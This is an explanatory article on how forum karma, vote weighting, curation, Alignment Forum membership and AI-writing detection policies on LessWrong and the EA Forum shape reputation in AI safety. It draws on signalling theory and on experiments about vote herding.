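# Forum karma, public writing and online visibility as reputation in AI safety

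## The forums, the people who read them, and why writing can stand in for a reputation

LessWrong, the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum are linked websites where people who work on AI safety, or would like to, publish essays, research notes and replies to one another. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes a user receives add up to their karma. Some readers award grants or hire staff, and some of them treat a person's forum writing as evidence of ability. A newcomer with no relevant degree and no friends in the field can therefore hope to earn, by writing, something like the reputation that a university or well-known employer would otherwise supply.

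### The three forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong in March 2009 with essays first written for a group blog called Overcoming Bias. The social and intellectual circle that grew up around the site is called the rationalist community. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry, Yudkowsky then turned to fiction, the essayist Scott Alexander left for a personal blog, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. A new full-time team relaunched the site on new code in late 2017. The team's founder thought the failing website was holding back the whole community, as the team recalled in 2021. That year it widened its work beyond LessWrong and took the name Lightcone Infrastructure.

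The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its posts cover global poverty and farmed animals as well as AI. The forum opened in 2014 and got a new version and a dedicated team in 2018, according to its own *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. *Changes to the EA Forum* explains that volunteers ran it in the early years and then handed it to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which still runs it. According to the forum's departing head in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), staff time has fallen from about five full-time posts before the 2025 cuts to a little over one and a half, and Toby Tremlett is now in charge of the forum and its moderators.

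The AI Alignment Forum is narrower. It opened in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for technical work, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. The LessWrong team also runs this forum, on the same database. Members' posts there automatically appear on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the AI Alignment Forum, but each site keeps its own karma. Membership is selective. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, said that 50 to 100 people could post without review. It advised everyone else to write good alignment posts on LessWrong and wait for members to notice.

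Two organisations run the three forums, and the sites' software has much in common. Programmers developed the EA Forum alongside LessWrong for years. The Centre for Effective Altruism is only now moving its forum to separate code, partly because it has less than one full-time engineer to maintain the old code (Etherington, 2026, *EA Forum Update*).

### Readers with grants and jobs to give

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the most important grantmaker for unknown writers. It made many small grants to individuals, largely for AI safety, but is now closing. One reason given in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* is that some of the grants its managers liked best, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward. In August 2026 EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, announced a replacement with full-time staff, the Transformative AI Fund, which aims in part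 to increase the number of organisations able to absorb new money. That may leave less room for individual applicants with a good blog post, though it is too early to know. The LTFF's past decisions are still useful evidence of how a funder reads forum writing. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

Hiring managers work at research nonprofits and AI companies. The best sign that their colleagues read the forums is the membership of the Alignment Forum. In 2021 its maintainers described the members as researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, together with their collaborators. An outsider posting on LessWrong had a fair chance of being read by a future employer's staff, though the membership doesn't show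 whether anyone was hired because of their posts.

These people would need a forum less in an older field. A hospital filling a research post can look at degrees, journal articles and references from professors the panel knows. AI safety has few degrees of its own, and its journals are only getting started. The Alignment Forum's founders preferred a forum to a journal because they wanted immediate publication, easy sharing and quality ratings from many readers at once, which they likened to peer review.

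MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, argued that forums and preprint servers gain speed by giving up quality certification and institutional legitimacy, and that trends and hype can draw readers away from work that deserves attention. Their Alignment Journal began inviting its first papers in September 2026. It will take mainly theoretical work and is unlikely for now to review papers on AI governance, so it offers policy researchers little. In the biographies of its editors and advisers, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Vanessa Kosoy, who made their names in alignment research, link to their LessWrong and Alignment Forum profiles as well as Google Scholar. Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy, professors with long careers in neighbouring fields, link only to academic pages.

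A stranger can also check forum writing using public material. The usual alternative is knowing people personally, which favours those who already live near the right offices and go to the right parties.

### Why a post can inform a stranger

The standard account of how an act can inform an employer comes from an economics paper, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so hiring is something like buying a lottery ticket. But the employer can see signals, which are traits the applicant is able to change, such as education. Spence's central point is that a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the more capable applicants less, whether in money, time or mental strain. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages would acquire it to the same degree.

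Spence's own example has weaker workers, each worth 1 to the employer, and stronger workers, each worth 2. A level *y* of education costs a weaker worker *y* and a stronger worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a bar *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the bar raises a worker's wage by 1, so weaker workers won't get the education if *y*\* is above 1, and stronger workers will if it is below 2. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are better, even though education in the example teaches nobody anything. A bar of 1.9 sorts people no better than a bar of 1.1, but it costs the stronger workers more.

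The same reasoning applies to a forum. In an invented example, a good post takes a strong candidate 40 hours to write and a weak candidate 120, because the weak one takes more wrong turns. Each expects a good post to bring career benefits worth 80 hours of work. Writing one would leave the strong candidate 40 hours ahead and the weak one 40 hours behind, so only strong candidates write, and a grantmaker can correctly infer strength from a good post. If one candidate in four is strong, seeing a good post raises the grantmaker's estimate that its writer is strong from 25% to 100%.

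Now suppose that a language model cuts the time needed to write a good post to 5 hours for both. At the old reward each candidate gains 75 hours by posting, so everybody posts, and a grantmaker looking at a good post is back at 25%. The reward then shrinks, since it existed only because readers believed that posts meant something. People might keep posting for fear of looking worse than other applicants if they have nothing to show, but a post would then be only a basic requirement for applicants.

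Equal time for both candidates is the extreme case. Suppose the strong candidate spends 30 of the 40 hours working out the idea, the weak one spends 90 of the 120, and the model does only the drafting. Their totals fall to 30 and 90 hours. The reward, worth 80 hours, still lies between them, so the signal survives. It weakens as models do more of the thinking.

Real candidates also differ in ways unrelated to ability. A parent with two free hours a week, or a researcher whose employer forbids publication, will find it hard to write publicly however strong they are, so a grantmaker can infer very little from their silence. Spence also noted that a signal may work for some types of job and not for others. Writing essays may well be easier for good conceptual researchers than for bad ones, while an employer may learn almost nothing from those essays about who can keep a training run from crashing.

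There is some evidence of what happens to a real market when writing becomes easy to produce, though it comes from freelance work. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to a coding job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. After they spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without the written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

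Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same platform behaved after it gave some members a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the platform's reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers, although they found no change in total hiring. It is also unclear whether employers moved to better evidence. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

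If forum readers respond similarly, they will rely more on karma and familiar names just when those become the main obstacle for newcomers. The comparison is loose, because a cover letter is short and nobody argues with it in public. Someone who writes a forum post has to answer questions in the comments, which should make bluffing harder.

The forums have begun to protect the value of writing as a signal. In 2026 LessWrong started requiring authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks, because a post is a kind of testimony and its author should be able to explain why they believe each sentence. One commenter called writing a thing yourself a "proof-of-work" that language models reduce or destroy. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule as worded would cover several of Nanda's own widely read posts, which a model had helped turn from dictation into prose. The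 moderators replied that those posts were fine because the automated detector would not have flagged them, and a dictated draft that a model has only lightly edited does not need a marked block. One moderator added the condition that an author, when questioned, should not end up disowning a claim the model had put in. That condition is more about accountability than time spent writing, and readers can hold an author accountable only if they can find that author again.

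### Names, pseudonyms and throwaways

Spence deliberately left this second source of trust out of the model. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so the signal's credibility has to come entirely from its cost. Forum users come back every week, and how much reputation they can build depends on the account they use.

With a real-name account, a person's reputation affects how readers treat their posts, and their posts affect their reputation elsewhere. A professor's standing lends weight to a first post, and a foolish post can come up in its author's job interview. A long-lived pseudonym, an invented name that someone keeps for years, starts with no reputation and builds a record that readers can search and judge like any other. To get a grant or a salary on the strength of that record, the author has to give up some privacy by telling the funder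 or employer who is behind the name. A throwaway account, or "burner account", is used for one purpose and then abandoned. It has no record for readers to trust or for the owner to lose. In the invented example, someone posting from a throwaway account would spend the 40 hours and have no way to claim the 80, so people generally use one for reasons other than career benefit, such as making a criticism they are afraid to sign.

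How much the account behind a claim matters depends on whether readers can check the claim themselves. Mathematicians once published a proof that had first appeared on the message board 4chan and credited it to an anonymous poster, since anyone competent could check the steps. But when someone reports that a director bullies staff, readers have little to go on except who is making the report.

### Karma, content and being known

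Someone who credits a job to "posting on LessWrong" could mean their karma, the content of their writing, or being known by name. Karma is a score that grows with every well-liked comment and depends partly on who votes, since high-karma users' votes count for more. The content is roughly what a careful reader would learn from the writing with the author's name and score hidden. Being known by name can come from a podcast or a workshop as easily as from a post.

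Karma often doesn't match the quality of someone's writing or their standing in the field. Someone who leaves hundreds of short, agreeable comments may end up with more karma than someone who posts one careful experiment. The moderators of the EA Forum (2026) warned that they would ban a user who fed popular posts to a model and asked it for thoughtful replies in order to grow a reputation. A senior researcher at an AI company may have no karma and need none. A grantmaker who reads the careful experiment and funds its author has responded to the content, even if votes put the post on the front page. Spence's argument applies most directly to content, because good content is harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones.

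The evidence on which of these affects who gets grants and jobs is very uneven. We can work out from the forums' rules how votes turn into prominence, but not whether any funder cares. Experiments can isolate the effect of a vote or of extra visibility. Grantmakers' published reasons and surveys of employers come closest to the decisions themselves, but people explaining a choice may leave out how they first noticed the candidate. The evidence on people who stay silent or hide their names is mostly individual cases, plus tests of how well software can identify an author from the text alone. Opinion polls give some evidence on how much a public link to effective altruism has hurt people since the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's main donors. Traffic figures give some evidence on whether the readers who matter still use the forums.

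## How votes, curation and membership rules produce standing

A vote on LessWrong or the EA Forum raises or lowers the score of a post or comment. It also changes the author's karma, which affects how much the author's own votes count. Users whose writing has been upvoted therefore have more influence over what other visitors see.

### What a vote is worth

A user casts a normal vote with one click and a strong vote by holding the button down. LessWrong developer jimrandomh and other contributors list how much each type of vote counts on that site, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same figures.

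| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong upvote, cast by holding the vote button down, adds ten points to a comment if the voter has 25,000 karma. Ten newcomers could add as much with normal votes. A newcomer with no karma has a strong vote worth no more than a normal one. Vote strength soon starts to grow much more slowly than karma, so a user with 25,000 karma has 25 times as much as a user with 1,000 but a strong vote only two-thirds stronger. Very few people are near the top of the scale. A few years ago, Yudkowsky's strong vote on LessWrong was worth 13 points.

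A score of 10 may therefore mean that ten newcomers liked a comment or that one veteran did. Hovering over the score shows the number of votes, according to LessWrong's FAQ, but a funder glancing at a profile probably won't check.

Veterans' power also depends on how much they hold back. Several LessWrong users have described casting fewer strong votes as those votes gained weight, because a ten-point vote overwhelms the score of a comment that would otherwise have three points. One thought it unethical to exaggerate their own voice, but expected this reluctance to fade once enough other people stopped sharing it.

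LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of. The EA Forum's guide recommends a strong upvote for something that will help people do good or that taught the voter something important. It advises against upvoting because one likes the author or downvoting because one disagrees. In 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement vote on comments so that readers could show disagreement without affecting karma. A comment can now have high karma and a negative agreement score, which roughly means that readers found it worth their time but wrong. A stranger can learn more from the two scores than from a single combined one, although annoyed readers can still vote a comment down on both.

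Karma also lets LessWrong authors moderate the comments under their own posts. Those with more than 50 karma can do this on their personal posts, and those with more than 2,000 can also do it on their front-page posts. They can delete comments, with or without a public notice, and ban particular users from their posts, so an established author has some control over which critics appear. The software automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

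### How a score becomes a place on the front page

LessWrong's home page orders recent posts by balancing score against age. It uses the formula of Hacker News, a technology news site. As Hacker News describes it, the basic calculation divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it:

rank = points / age^*g*

With an illustrative exponent *g* of 1.5, a day-old post with 100 points ranks level with a six-hour-old post with 12.5, because at a quarter of the age the divisor is one-eighth as large. One strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma would supply most of those 12.5 points. Posts sink as they age whatever their score, and doubling a post's points keeps it above any given level for about 59% longer. Early points therefore raise a post's rank the most, even before counting any tendency of later voters to follow earlier ones.

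An author's karma indirectly raises the ranking of their posts on the EA Forum, though not on Hacker News. The EA Forum's software strongly upvotes each author's own posts by default, according to a participant in a poll about vote strength run by a user called Henry. An author with 10,000 karma starts with 9 points and a newcomer with 1. Another user complained that a post with two authors had received a strong vote from each and started at 8 or 9, well above other posts published at the same time. This lead matters little for a post that reaches 150 points, but it could matter in the first hour for one that would otherwise get ten.

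Moderators decide which posts enter this competition. On LessWrong they review every new post and classify it as front-page or personal. Visitors see only front-page posts by default, and these must be relevant to the site's main interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. On the EA Forum, moderators check each new user's first contribution and either allow it on the front page, leave it on the author's personal blog, or ban the user, mostly for spam. In 2026 they reported moving more weak or off-topic posts to personal blogs over the previous year.

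Posts about the movement itself collect more votes on the EA Forum because anyone can have an opinion about a conference or a scandal, whereas few readers can judge a paper on interpretability. In June 2022 the forum began ranking these community posts as if they had 25% less karma when shown to most existing users, and 50% less when shown to new accounts and logged-out visitors. Lizka and Ben, who worked on the forum, were more than 90% sure that they would do something about karma overrating such posts. They considered giving the posts a separate tab and renaming the "Top" sort order to make clearer what karma measures. One commenter pointed out that changing the ranking leaves the incentive in place, since authors keep all the karma. A karma total can therefore be a poor sign of research ability, because its owner may have earned most of it by commenting on the movement's disputes.

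### Curation and the annual review

Curation depends on moderators' judgement more directly than the front page does. LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week that they consider especially well written, insightful or important. The site puts a star beside each post's title, emails the post to subscribers, and gives the three latest their own place on the home page. In January 2025 the email list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and over half typically opened the email, so more than 15,000 people could be expected to see at least a curated post's title. Moderators choose only from front-page posts, which excludes organisational announcements and almost all news.

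Votes and curation both reward a post while it is new. Each winter, LessWrong also reviews posts that are one to two years old to find out which still look good. It calls this review something like its peer review process. Users first cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and a post needs two of these votes to advance. They then write reviews and critiques for four weeks, and a post that gets no written review drops out. In the last two weeks, they vote on the remaining posts.

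The final round uses quadratic voting. In its standard form, each voter has a fixed number of points, and giving one post *n* votes uses *n*² points. Voters can still give more votes to posts they feel strongly about, but each extra vote for the same post takes more points than the last. A voter with 100 points can give ten votes to one post, or five votes to each of four posts, for a total of 20.

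Posts that place highly in the review appear on a "Best of LessWrong" page, some with specially made art, and the team turned the first three years' winners into books. The results for posts from 2024 came out in February 2026. For a funder, a good result in the review should be better evidence than the original score, because voters have had a year to notice mistakes and reviewers have had to write down their reasons. But the result comes too late for someone applying for a first grant this spring, and the voters are still LessWrong users, so the review won't filter out a fashion that lasts two years.

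### The dispute over weighted votes

Henry's poll asked EA Forum users whether vote power should scale with karma. Henry worried that this scaling would encourage groupthink. People with dominant views would earn karma, gain stronger votes and use them to reward posts they agree with, while dissenters would see their comments sink and stop writing.

Supporters of weighted voting worry more about crowds. One of the people who built LessWrong's system thought weighted voting had helped the site on average. They argued that on most of the internet, whoever turns up when something becomes popular dominates the vote, and that the top posts on a specialised Reddit board often have little to do with its subject. In the EA Forum discussion, one defender said weighted votes help make moderation sustainable, and that they usually agreed when voters had pushed a post below zero. They also asked for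 examples of the system going wrong.

An opponent replied that the forum gets about ten posts and 30 comments on a typical day, and that volunteers moderate a Reddit board about Excel with roughly three times the activity. The answer was that the system also has to work on unusual days, such as when FTX collapses or an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom becomes public, and that a spreadsheet board rarely faces anything similar. That seems right, but it supports giving brand-new accounts weak votes and doesn't explain why someone with 10,000 karma should have a stronger vote than someone with 1,000.

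The supporters' case depends on karma tracking good judgement. Several thought that it does, at least roughly, and one compared the system to a market in which influence goes to people with a good record. But a trader who is wrong about the world eventually loses money, whereas a forum user can be wrong and still gain karma if other users like what they wrote. One critic said that the people with the most karma are those who comment a lot in the forum's prevailing tone.

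Weighting votes by karma gives a majority some extra advantage, but not a runaway one. One participant imagined two factions, of 67 and 33 people, each of which upvotes only its own side. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments score about twice as high. If vote strength rose in proportion to karma, the larger faction's members would soon have votes twice as strong and scores four times as high, then eight times, then sixteen. The participant was relieved that the real scale isn't proportional. If each member of the smaller faction has 2,500 karma and each member of the larger one has 5,000, their strong votes are worth 7 and 8, and the larger side's lead grows from 2.0 times to about 2.3.

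Weighting does more harm when few people vote. Another participant gave the example of a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Three-quarters of the voters liked the comment, but its total is −6, which the participant recalled as low enough for the site to hide it. They blamed the unlimited use of strong votes more than the weighting itself. Someone with 100 karma who strong-votes all the time can move more points than a veteran who seldom does. They proposed counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when deciding whether to hide a comment. The three downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment's total would be +5.

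Another complaint was about retaliation. Bob Jacobs had argued on the forum against "human biodiversity", a label for claims about genetic differences between races, and reported that people then downvoted his older, unrelated posts as well. Because karma determines how much a user's votes count, this also weakened his future votes, so the system gives each side a reason to downvote whatever its opponents write. The forum's rules forbid mass downvoting, but even administrators can't see who cast a vote unless they suspect abuse, so a few scattered hostile votes will go unnoticed.

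Participants suggested stopping the scale at 1,000 karma, narrowing the gap between newcomers and veterans, basing vote strength on how many different people have upvoted a user, and requiring a written comment with each strong vote. The published table still has all sixteen steps. Another proposal was to show a random voting guideline whenever a user's mouse passes over the voting buttons. A staff member replied that this was on the list but probably wouldn't be worth doing, given how few resources they had.

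Nobody in the discussion had figures on whether incumbents entrench their taste. One supporter suggested testing this by comparing the most upvoted posts with the views of the highest-karma users, but doubted that those users shared a single view, since the second-highest account belonged to Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team and is one of the Centre for Effective Altruism's sharpest critics. Another wanted to know how much of a popular post's score comes from people with ordinary votes. The opinions in the thread are poor evidence either way because, as Jacobs pointed out, people whom the karma system drives off the forum don't answer its polls.

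### The Alignment Forum's gate

The Alignment Forum relies on a small group of trusted readers instead of a crowd. The Alignment Forum FAQ answers "Maybe but not definitely!" to the question of whether someone who works as an alignment researcher should be a member. An invitation is likely only after several existing members have become excited about the person's work. The bar is high because any member can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum, which makes membership closer to a seat on a conference committee than to permission to submit a paper. In practice, the moderators and a handful of members do almost all the promoting.

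Membership also determines whose votes count toward the Alignment Forum's separate karma score, which LessWrong displays next to an omega sign. When a member votes on something that appears on both sites, the vote changes both scores. Anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score. Readers can therefore see the invited researchers' rating separately from the overall one, which is about as close as the forums come to a published peer rating.

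Outsiders can find it hard to learn how to become members. In 2020 a PhD student who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside machine-learning models, applied twice through the website, the second time with more detail about their research, and heard nothing. The student was writing a long review of the interpretability literature with an existing member, who contacted a moderator in December. The moderator suggested posting on LessWrong and waiting for promotion. The student didn't want the review to appear only there, because academic colleagues would take LessWrong for a site about rationality. A third application also went unanswered. The review finally appeared in April 2021 under the co-author's account, and the student, though listed as an author, could not reply to comments on it. The co-author asked again and learned that nobody was in charge of admitting members.

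After the student complained publicly, one of the people running the forum apologised at length and explained that the inability to comment was a bug. The moderator said the "application" only submitted information for the team to look at when it next decided to send out invitations, and that the form should have made this clearer. The team had considered the student and decided not to offer membership for now without more relevant papers or excellent references. The moderator conceded that the team might overlook interpretability researchers, who can publish in ordinary computer science venues where it was less likely to notice their work.

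The moderator largely defended the principle of restricted membership. Nearly every researcher the team consulted while planning the forum had refused to take part in an open one, the moderator said, and the restriction was almost the only thing that attracted them. The moderator added that trial memberships would anger the people who failed them, and that anyone could comment on LessWrong immediately, which was easier than getting into a journal. The student replied that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting this review onto the forum, and that a system so dependent on trust risked looking like an old boys' club.

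The student had a point about acquaintance. When an earlier member asked why they had been let in, a moderator listed the usual routes: writing good comments on LessWrong, being known to the moderator for good alignment work, or coming to an event whose attendees the team thought should be members. The last route is much easier for someone who lives near the right people, though a stranger can still get in through comments.

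Soon afterwards, in August 2021, the forum began letting non-members submit posts directly and wait a few days for a decision. Membership remained selective, and one commenter on the FAQ said the purpose was to let researchers trust everything they read there, even if the forum missed some good work. An employer can infer from a candidate's membership that several established researchers thought well of the candidate's work, but can infer very little from a lack of membership.

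### Gates against machine-written text

Votes are a poor defence against text that only looks good, because readers have already wasted their time on a post by the time they know enough to downvote it. The EA Forum's moderators had seen many posts that seemed worth reading but, on closer inspection, contained no ideas or only a couple of bullet points' worth. In 2026 both forums therefore began using automatic detectors as well as votes.

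LessWrong's earlier rule asked authors who used a model to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators admitted that the style requirement amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The March 2026 policy, which uses marked blocks for AI text and treats a post as the author's testimony, was partly an attempt to fix that.

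LessWrong requires a block for anything a model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and for anything a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. Text that a model only lightly edited is exempt, and so is code. Authors who use a model to find a fact or work out an argument don't need a block if they write it up alone, without borrowing the model's phrasing.

The other half of the policy, which covers established users, affects standing more. Their posts go live without review and had largely escaped the automatic check. Under the new rule, the software rejects their posts too if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold, and the moderators also lowered that threshold. High-karma users are not exempt. When someone asked whether they might be better than newcomers at judging their own AI-assisted writing, a moderator replied that a number of them had also been getting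 it wrong, though less often. An author who stands behind a heavily edited text can ask the moderators to let them leave out the block.

LessWrong has a stricter rule for newcomers, who may not use any AI text in their first submissions. The site's introductory material likens a first post to a job application. Since March, the moderators have added advice that people who aren't fluent in English write in their own language, then have a model translate the text word for word without improving it.

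One objection was that good writing done jointly with a model can't be separated into human and machine blocks. Another was that the line between light and heavy editing depends on the moderators' taste, and that scrupulous authors will obey the rule while others quietly gain from breaking it. A moderator answered that the new policy was almost strictly more permissive than the old one. That is formally true, but it doesn't help established authors whom the old rule had never affected. In *A letter to the Editor*, Richard argued on behalf of newcomers, accepting that moderators should reject blatant machine text but asking for "quality control, not a purity test", so that an informative post could find readers even if a model had helped to write it. One moderator instead wanted the site to discourage AI writing more firmly, and would trust it mainly from people who had written, or obviously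 could write, several posts with more than 100 karma.

One user's experience gave some support to the moderators' doubts about authors' self-assessment. The user had protested that they were two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictated and then tidied up by a model, and could see no difference from their normal writing. They later reported that the transcripts were basically useless and that they were rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had left out too much for other readers to follow. This is a single case, but it shows that an author can mistake fluent text for a finished explanation.

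The EA Forum labels AI-written posts rather than rejecting them. Its first policy required authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. People who had used a model only for research added unnecessary disclosures, while people who posted careless machine-written text claimed to have edited it substantially. On 3 July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) replaced disclosure with an automatic scan by Pangram, a commercial detector. A post is now either unlabelled or labelled as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see their label while the post is still a draft and can dispute it with the moderators. Comments are not labelled. The policy page still showed this version on 2 November 2026.

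A mistaken label probably harms an author less than a mistaken rejection, since people can still read the post, but it may still do some harm. Under the first policy, one user worried that readers would prejudge any post with a disclosure, and that authors might avoid useful tools and write worse posts so that they wouldn't need one. The moderator who wrote the policy agreed that it was partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for final drafts, but expected that it would rarely make posts worse.

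Other users thought the forum was policing the wrong thing. Busy senior researchers have long talked their ideas through with junior colleagues who then write them up, and one commenter saw no reason to treat a model differently. A defender of labels answered that readers can use karma to sort good arguments from bad ones, but not to find out whose words they are reading. Labels help with that, but not with the thinking behind the words, which a funder would most like to know about. A writer who lets a model do the research and reasoning, then types out the conclusions by hand, gets no label on the EA Forum and needs no block on LessWrong.

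## What experiments show about votes and online visibility

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether karma helps people get grants or jobs in AI safety. Such an experiment would give randomly chosen authors extra votes or readers and then follow their applications, perhaps for years. Researchers have tested parts of this question elsewhere. On news sites, they have added votes at random to see how much a final score depends on luck. In economics, they have publicised randomly chosen job candidates to see whether employers responded.

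### How one early vote changes a final score

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, studied a social news site, which they could not name, where users vote comments up or down. For five months they randomly gave new comments a false upvote, a false downvote or, for comparison, no false vote, so the groups should have been about equally good. The sample was 101,281 comments, which users viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013).

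The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an unaltered one. If 50 in every 1,000 first viewers would have upvoted anyway, this relative increase would raise the number to about 66. Comments with a false upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

This is herding, in which people follow earlier voters instead of judging independently. The first reader sees a slightly higher score, takes it as a hint that the comment is good, and becomes a little more likely to upvote. If they do, the next reader sees an even higher score. Downvotes could have cancelled the false vote, but readers didn't downvote these comments noticeably more than others, so the early lead grew.

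At least part of the false votes' effect came from readers changing their opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the team had followed the same users over time and found little sign that the false votes had simply attracted people who upvote everything. The false votes did draw more people into voting, but they also raised the share of upvotes within groups of similar users.

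False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers added downvotes of their own, while others upvoted to correct a score that looked unfair, and these reactions roughly cancelled out.

A test on Reddit, a much larger site, had a different result for downvotes. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) wrote a program that picked a new post every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal chances. A second program did the same for comments. They recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own vote.

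Among 93,019 posts, a false upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a false downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts given a false upvote were about 25% more likely than untreated ones to reach 2,000 points. Among 96,486 comments, a false upvote did not significantly raise the average score, while a false downvote lowered it by 37%. These averages are unreliable because a few very popular items dominate them. Tests based on the order of the scores are less sensitive to such items, and they still showed differences between the treated and untreated groups, including for upvoted comments.

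Downvotes may have done so much more damage on Reddit because of how the two sites display comments. Muchnik and colleagues' site did not sort comments by popularity, so readers who wanted to correct an unfair downvote could still see the comment. Reddit sorts comments by their votes and by default displays only the top 200, so one early downvote in a long discussion can hide a comment before anyone upvotes it. Glenski and Weninger thought this was probably the reason, but they could not check because they hadn't recorded each comment's position on the page.

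They also attributed most of the gain for upvoted posts to visibility. Upvotes on Reddit push a post up the page, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Herding on such a site therefore works in two ways, since a higher score changes both what readers think of a post and how many people read it. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the first experiment, concluded that the bias would be worse on forums that sort by popularity, as LessWrong does.

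Neither experiment measured quality separately, so the random votes show that a score is partly luck, but not how much of the rest reflects good reasoning rather than a catchy title. If luck moves a typical total by 10% or 25%, a funder shouldn't prefer a post with 50 points to one with 40 based on score alone. One stray vote is unlikely to explain a gap between 20 and 200, although several early votes from an author's friends could have a larger effect than the single vote in these experiments.

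### Herding among specialists who know each other

The closest thing to a test on the AI safety forums is a small experiment that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern began on LessWrong in 2012. Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes the method. After publishing a post, the writer flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" from a second account, followed by a stock reason such as "not enough math". The second account didn't vote on the post. Gwern invited other frequent authors to join in, and recorded each post's karma a month later.

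The experiment covered only 17 posts. The eight that got praise averaged 44 karma and the nine that got criticism averaged 21. One popular post by Scott Alexander accounts for much of that gap, and without it the average for praised posts falls to 33. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11 with Alexander's post and 0.20 without). Gwern's 95% interval for the full set ran from a 55-point advantage for praise to an 11-point disadvantage, so the data fit a strong herding effect about as well as no effect.

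Readers also voted the planted empty criticisms down to about −6 on average, while the equally empty praise stayed near zero. This resembles how users corrected unfair downvotes on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied, and it suggests that some readers will defend a newcomer who gets one thoughtless negative comment.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thought the effect of visible karma was probably larger than Gwern's design could detect, because a displayed score of +25 should sway readers more than one stranger writing "upvoted". In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, Turner proposed hiding karma and agreement scores for the first hour after someone posts a comment, then showing them below the text.

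The main objection was that readers need to see the score before they read. Oliver Habryka said he read perhaps a tenth of what he scrolled past, and that people used karma to decide which tenth. Another participant had tried hiding karma, but lost much of their motivation to read anything and switched it back on after about a week. They took that loss of motivation as a bad sign about their own reading.

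Some habits on the site work against herding. One participant said they often gave a strong upvote to a comment that had drawn an undeserved early downvote, then removed it once other people's votes had lifted the score. This is possible only when scores are visible. Two others said a high score made them look harder for a flaw, one because finding it would earn more status and the other because more people were being misled. When someone suggested settling the matter by randomly showing users different designs, a respondent said hundreds of hours spent on such tests had taught them basically nothing useful. The site's evidence about herding is still anecdotal.

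A small readership probably makes early votes matter more. If only 15 people vote on a post, the first vote is a large share of the total and few later readers can correct it. Readers' expertise may make early votes matter less. MIT News reported that Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A technical post on interpretability might therefore herd less than an argument about the effective altruism movement. This is a guess based on topic labels from a general news site, and the economist Matthew Jackson said at the time that nobody knew whether subjectivity, emotion or something else explained the pattern.

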